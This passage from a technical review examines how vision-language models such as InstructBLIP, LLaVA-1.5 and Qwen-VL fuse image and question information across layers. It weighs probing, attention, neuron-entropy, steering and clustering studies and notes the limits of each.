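Each of LLaVA's 576 image tokens corresponds to a patch, unlike InstructBLIP's 32. *Slot-VLM* (2024) plotted the cross-attention of BLIP-2's Q-Former on two images and found that the same query focused on different regions in different attention heads, with no clear sign that each query had its own meaning. Experiments that replace or block "the tokens on the bed" therefore have no direct equivalent in InstructBLIP.

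In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested what information remains after the encoder, the connector and the language model. They averaged each component's output vectors and trained a linear probe on each average. They also scored the models' written answers. The results below are for the 7B models. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time for objects and breeds, and 25% for counting and spatial relations.

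| Task | Model | Encoder | Connector | Language model | Written answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common objects | InstructBLIP | 98.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 70.0 |
| Common objects | LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Dog breeds | InstructBLIP | 93.6 | 92.6 | 28.5 | 12.0 |
| Dog breeds | LLaVA-1.5 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Counting | InstructBLIP | 96.6 | 95.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
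| Counting | LLaVA-1.5 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Spatial relations | InstructBLIP | 50.4 | 57.0 | 27.7 | 26.8 |
| Spatial relations | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

The Q-Former preserves the identity and number of objects at least as well as LLaVA's connector, although it passes on far fewer vectors. The large losses on breeds appear only at the output of the language model. Because the last layer holds what the model needs to predict its next word, these losses don't show where in the language model information about the breed disappears, or whether it was ever missing from the middle layers. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the losses to poor joint training of the connector and language model, and note that only 0.17% of LLaVA's instruction data concerns dog breeds.

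They also conclude that the vision encoder loses information about spatial arrangement, but their results for LLaVA count against this. Its written answers were right 63% of the time, while Vicuna without the image scored 25.6%. The language model must therefore have obtained the arrangement from the image tokens. Training on spatial questions could teach the model to use that information, but could not restore what the encoder had lost about a particular picture. More likely, the probe couldn't detect the arrangement because the vectors had been averaged, and an average doesn't preserve which vector came from which patch.

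The probe did better on spatial relations at InstructBLIP's connector (57.0%) than at BLIP-2's (50.0%), although the encoder score was the same. We would expect this if the Q-Former starts to process the question, but instruction tuning also changed the Q-Former in other ways. InstructBLIP's written answers were still close to chance. The language model also matters. On VSR, a true-or-false test of spatial relations, Dai and colleagues report 64.8% for InstructBLIP with FlanT5-XL and 54.3% with Vicuna-7B.

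However, InstructBLIP is less accurate on small details. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, grouped questions about text in photographs by the size of the text. InstructBLIP answered 45.3% correctly when the text was large and 21.8% when it covered less than half a percent of the image. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell less, from 50.7% to 39.4%, but it had been trained on this dataset and takes larger images. When the researchers added a close-up of the small text, both models scored about 70%. Giving the question to the Q-Former evidently doesn't make up for detail that the encoder can't resolve.

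### The layer-by-layer evidence is thin

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues also measured where InstructBLIP looks. They multiplied the attention from the answer position to each image token by that token's attention to each patch:

$$A_j^{m,k} = \sum_{t=1}^{32} w_t^{m}\, c_{tj}^{k}$$

Here *w* is the attention to image token *t* in layer *m* of the language model, and *c* is that token's attention to patch *j* in the Q-Former's cross-attention layer *k*. They divided the result by its value when the model was asked to describe the image in general, which reduces the influence of patches that attract attention regardless of the question. In most combinations of layers, the region containing the answer received more of this relative attention than the average region of the same size, even when the model answered wrongly.

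In InstructBLIP, however, both *w* and *c* can change with the question. If the language model distributes its attention over the 32 tokens identically for both prompts but the Q-Former shifts towards the relevant text, the relative attention to that text still rises. A plot against *m* would then make it look as if the language model had found the text. The measurement shows that the whole system focuses on the right region, but it can't separate the contributions of the two networks. Holding the Q-Former's output fixed while changing the question given to the language model would separate them.

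Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, made a more direct comparison between the layers of InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT, both built on Vicuna-7B. They ran the models on five kinds of image-question data: everyday scenes, medicine, documents, driving and aerial photographs. For each unit in a feed-forward network, which they call a neuron, they calculated how often it was active in each domain. They scaled the five frequencies to add up to one and computed the entropy:

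$$E_u = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_{u,i}\,\log p_{u,i}$$

A neuron that is active only for medical data has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active in all five domains has the maximum, log 5. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy counted as domain-specific.

In both language models, the trend in the number of these neurons reversed at an intermediate layer and again near the output. Huo and colleagues propose three stages: the early layers align the image with the space of words, the middle layers process it in a more general form, and the late layers produce the response. This resembles the usual account, but the counts alone don't establish what each stage does. They cover text tokens as well as image tokens, and text makes up a much larger share of the input in InstructBLIP, which has only 32 image tokens. A neuron could count as medical because it responds to medical words in the questions.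 The similarity between the curves may also come from Vicuna itself.

Other evidence on InstructBLIP adds little. *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* includes the model in its masking experiments, but these have the problems with zeroed tokens discussed earlier. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to InstructBLIP, but at only one middle layer. These results are compatible with the usual order of stages inside InstructBLIP's language model, but they are much weaker evidence than the combined skipping, merging and patching experiments on LLaVA-1.5.

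### When the question comes before the image

In a model with a causal mask, putting the question before the image lets image tokens attend to the question but prevents question tokens from attending to the image. This rules out the route LLaVA uses to compare objects, in which information passes from the image through the question tokens to the answer position. The model must instead combine image and question at the image tokens or at the text positions after them.

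*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) studied what happens to the image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Most of the pictures contained two or three simple shapes in different colours, each covering a four-by-four block of image tokens. A question, such as "What shapes are above the green square?", came before the picture in the model's input.

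The team trained a linear probe at each layer to tell whether an object was the one the question referred to. In Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. Accuracy stayed at chance in every layer when the text before the image was empty or only described objects, so the probe could not guess the answer from the image alone.

To test whether the model uses this information, they recorded an object's hidden states under two questions, one that referred to the object and one that did not. They averaged the difference over many pictures to get a single direction for "this object is relevant", then added it to objects' hidden states or subtracted it. For example, when Qwen2.5-VL was asked to count the green shapes in a picture that had one, adding the direction to a blue cross's hidden states could change the answer from 1 to 2.

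This kind of edit succeeded about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for yes-or-no and spatial questions. Random vectors of the same size did worse. The direction also worked on photographs, and a direction taken from one task usually worked on another, although the one from spatial questions didn't transfer to counting. This is strong evidence that image tokens can carry a general mark of relevance. But the researchers edited 15 adjacent layers at a time, more than half of the model, so the intervention is weak evidence about the depth at which the mark matters.

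### Changes in how objects are encoded

Song and colleagues then asked whether the question also changes how the image tokens encode colour and shape. They built a concept vector for each attribute *a*, such as red, from 1,000 pictures with no preceding text:

$$V_a^{\ell} = \frac{\mu_a^{\ell}-\mu^{\ell}}{\lVert\mu_a^{\ell}-\mu^{\ell}\rVert}$$

Here *μ*ₐ is the average state of objects with the attribute and *μ* is the average over all objects. Each of the 16 token positions within an object has its own vector. The dot product between an object's states and these vectors, averaged over the positions, measures how strongly the object encodes the attribute.

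An instruction to focus on shape strengthened the representation of each object's shape more than that of its colour, and an instruction to focus on colour did the opposite. An attribute could also become stronger without being named in the question. When the question changed from the object left of a blue square to the one on its right, the newly relevant object's colour and shape both became stronger in the late layers. Attributes absent from the picture changed much less, so the increase wasn't just due to larger hidden states. The increase appeared several layers after the mark of relevance had become readable.

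The question changed the encoding of shape at earlier layers than the encoding of colour. In a separate test with one object per picture, a question about shape made the encodings of same-shaped objects relatively more similar at layers 16, 19 and 22 of Qwen2.5-VL. The effect for colour was weaker and visible only by layers 25 and 28. Since the model has 28 layers, these are relative depths of about 0.6 to 0.8 for shape and 0.9 to 1 for colour. Both attributes may have been readable much earlier, because the test measured only when the question changes their encoding.

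Two interventions tested whether the changes affect the answer. In one, the team froze the relevant object's image tokens from a chosen layer onwards and measured how much higher the model scored the right colour than the other object's colour. This gap shrank wherever the freeze began, even in the last layers. This shows that later updates to those tokens help, but freezing stops every update, including any unrelated to strengthening attributes. The smaller gap also shows only that the model became less confident, which is a weaker result than a change in its answers.

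The other, more specific intervention added or subtracted concept vectors at either the relevant or the irrelevant object in layers 20, 22 and 24. Editing the relevant object changed the difference in scores much more. The text positions were therefore still using the colour and shape in that object's tokens at a relative depth of 0.7 to 0.86, where LLaVA-1.5 depends much less on its image tokens.

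Prompt order may not cause this late use. In their own experiments, Saporita and colleagues found strong direct flow from the image in the last layers of the same Qwen model. Recoding also doesn't guarantee better answers. Song and colleagues cite a study in which putting text before the image brought modest gains on three perceptual tasks, while *Ask Twice, Look Twice* reports mostly losses.

### Encoder features at several layers

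Qwen3-VL uses a design called DeepStack, which gives the language model features from several levels of the vision encoder. Some enter at the input, as in LLaVA, and others are added to the image tokens in several early layers. An image token's state at those layers therefore combines earlier processing in the language model with new output from the encoder.

Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, compared Qwen3-VL-8B with LLaVA-1.5-7B. They sampled up to ten image tokens and ten text tokens from each of many captioned pictures and sorted their hidden states into 8,192 neighbourhoods, separately for each layer. The method describes a state in neighbourhood *k* as

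$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

where *μ*ₖ is the centre, *W*ₖ contains the ten directions in which states in that neighbourhood mainly vary, *z* gives the position along them, and ε is noise. A neighbourhood counted as mixed if neither image tokens nor text tokens made up at least 80% of its members.

| Relative depth | Mixed neighbourhoods in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Mixed neighbourhoods in Qwen3-VL-8B |
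| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0 (layer 8) | 464 (layer 9) |
| 0.50 | 55 (layer 16) | 61 (layer 18) |
| 0.75 | not measured | 128 (layer 27) |
| 0.91 | 472 (layer 29) | not measured |

In LLaVA, mixing increases with depth. In Qwen3-VL, it is highest early, falls to 0.7% of neighbourhoods, then partly recovers to 1.6%. Both patterns held when the team varied the 80% threshold between 70% and 90%, and the LLaVA pattern also held with between 1,024 and 16,384 neighbourhoods. Even where mixing was most common, over 94% of neighbourhoods were not mixed, and three layers per model give only a rough curve.

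Kachko and colleagues describe the LLaVA result as progressive late fusion, but the method measures similarity between tokens, not the movement of information. LLaVA has no mixed neighbourhoods at layer 8, which is about where Palacios and colleagues found that skipping layers does the most harm. By layer 29, where mixing is most common, the model hardly depends on its image tokens. The image information must therefore have moved while image and text tokens still occupied separate regions.

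In one of LLaVA's mixed neighbourhoods at layer 29, the image patches are associated with rockets, while the text tokens include "launch" from captions about a tennis player and a pop artist. The similarity seems to come from the word itself, which fits Neo and colleagues' finding that image tokens become readable as vocabulary entries in LLaVA's late layers.

In steering experiments, the team gave the models a plain grey picture and moved its image tokens towards the centre of a neighbourhood. At layer 8 of LLaVA, this could make the model write fluently about the neighbourhood's concept even when text tokens dominated the neighbourhood. The median score for these text-dominated neighbourhoods was 1.24 out of 2, close to the 1.31 for neighbourhoods dominated by image tokens. The model can therefore use a text-like state at an image position before the two kinds of token naturally mix. The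 scores use the best of 15 steering strengths for each concept, so they show what is possible under favourable conditions.

The dip in the middle of Qwen3-VL doesn't necessarily mean that image and text lose their correspondence either. In separate tests, the team tried to find the matching item among 1,000 object classes, such as the written name for a photograph. In several of these tests at middle layers, comparing the raw hidden states found the right match less than 1% of the time, while comparing each state's neighbourhood and its position within that neighbourhood succeeded more than 27% of the time.

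DeepStack is a plausible cause of the early mixing, but the comparison can't establish it because the two models also have different encoders, language models and training data. We might even expect additional visual features to make image tokens less like text, unless the connectors have learned to convert those features into a text-like form. Switching off the extra inputs in Qwen3-VL, or training otherwise identical models with and without them, would be a better test.

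### Which parts depend on LLaVA's design

The depth of the middle phase varies even among models that keep LLaVA's token order and single entry point. In the skipping experiments, the layers that were most harmful to skip ranged from a relative depth of about 0.25 in LLaVA-1.5 to 0.44 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Something besides token order and entry point must therefore affect where the phases begin and end.

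Token order determines where fusion can happen. When the question comes first in Qwen2.5-VL, fusion also happens at the image tokens, which LLaVA's usual order rules out. Fusion still develops mainly after the early layers, so the sequence of perception followed by question-specific processing partly holds.

InstructBLIP blurs that sequence differently. Its Q-Former may already have selected information for the question, so it would be wrong to call the early layers of its language model a purely perceptual stage.

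When image features enter the language model at a single point, visual processing can be treated as finished before the language model starts. DeepStack adds new features from the encoder after the language model has started, so perception and the first stages of language processing overlap by design. The similarity between image and text tokens also rises steadily in LLaVA but not in Qwen3-VL, and DeepStack may or may not be the cause.

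The late phase has some support outside LLaVA. Kachko and colleagues found that steering only the image tokens mostly failed to change the text at layer 27 of Qwen3-VL, as it did at layer 29 of LLaVA. They suggest that the language model has already absorbed the visual information by then, although their method also worked poorly on text tokens at these depths. In Qwen2.5-VL, however, edits to the relevant object still affected the answer's score at layer 24 of 28. The degree of late independence from the image therefore differs between models, and the present evidence doesn't tie it to either token order or where the image enters the model.
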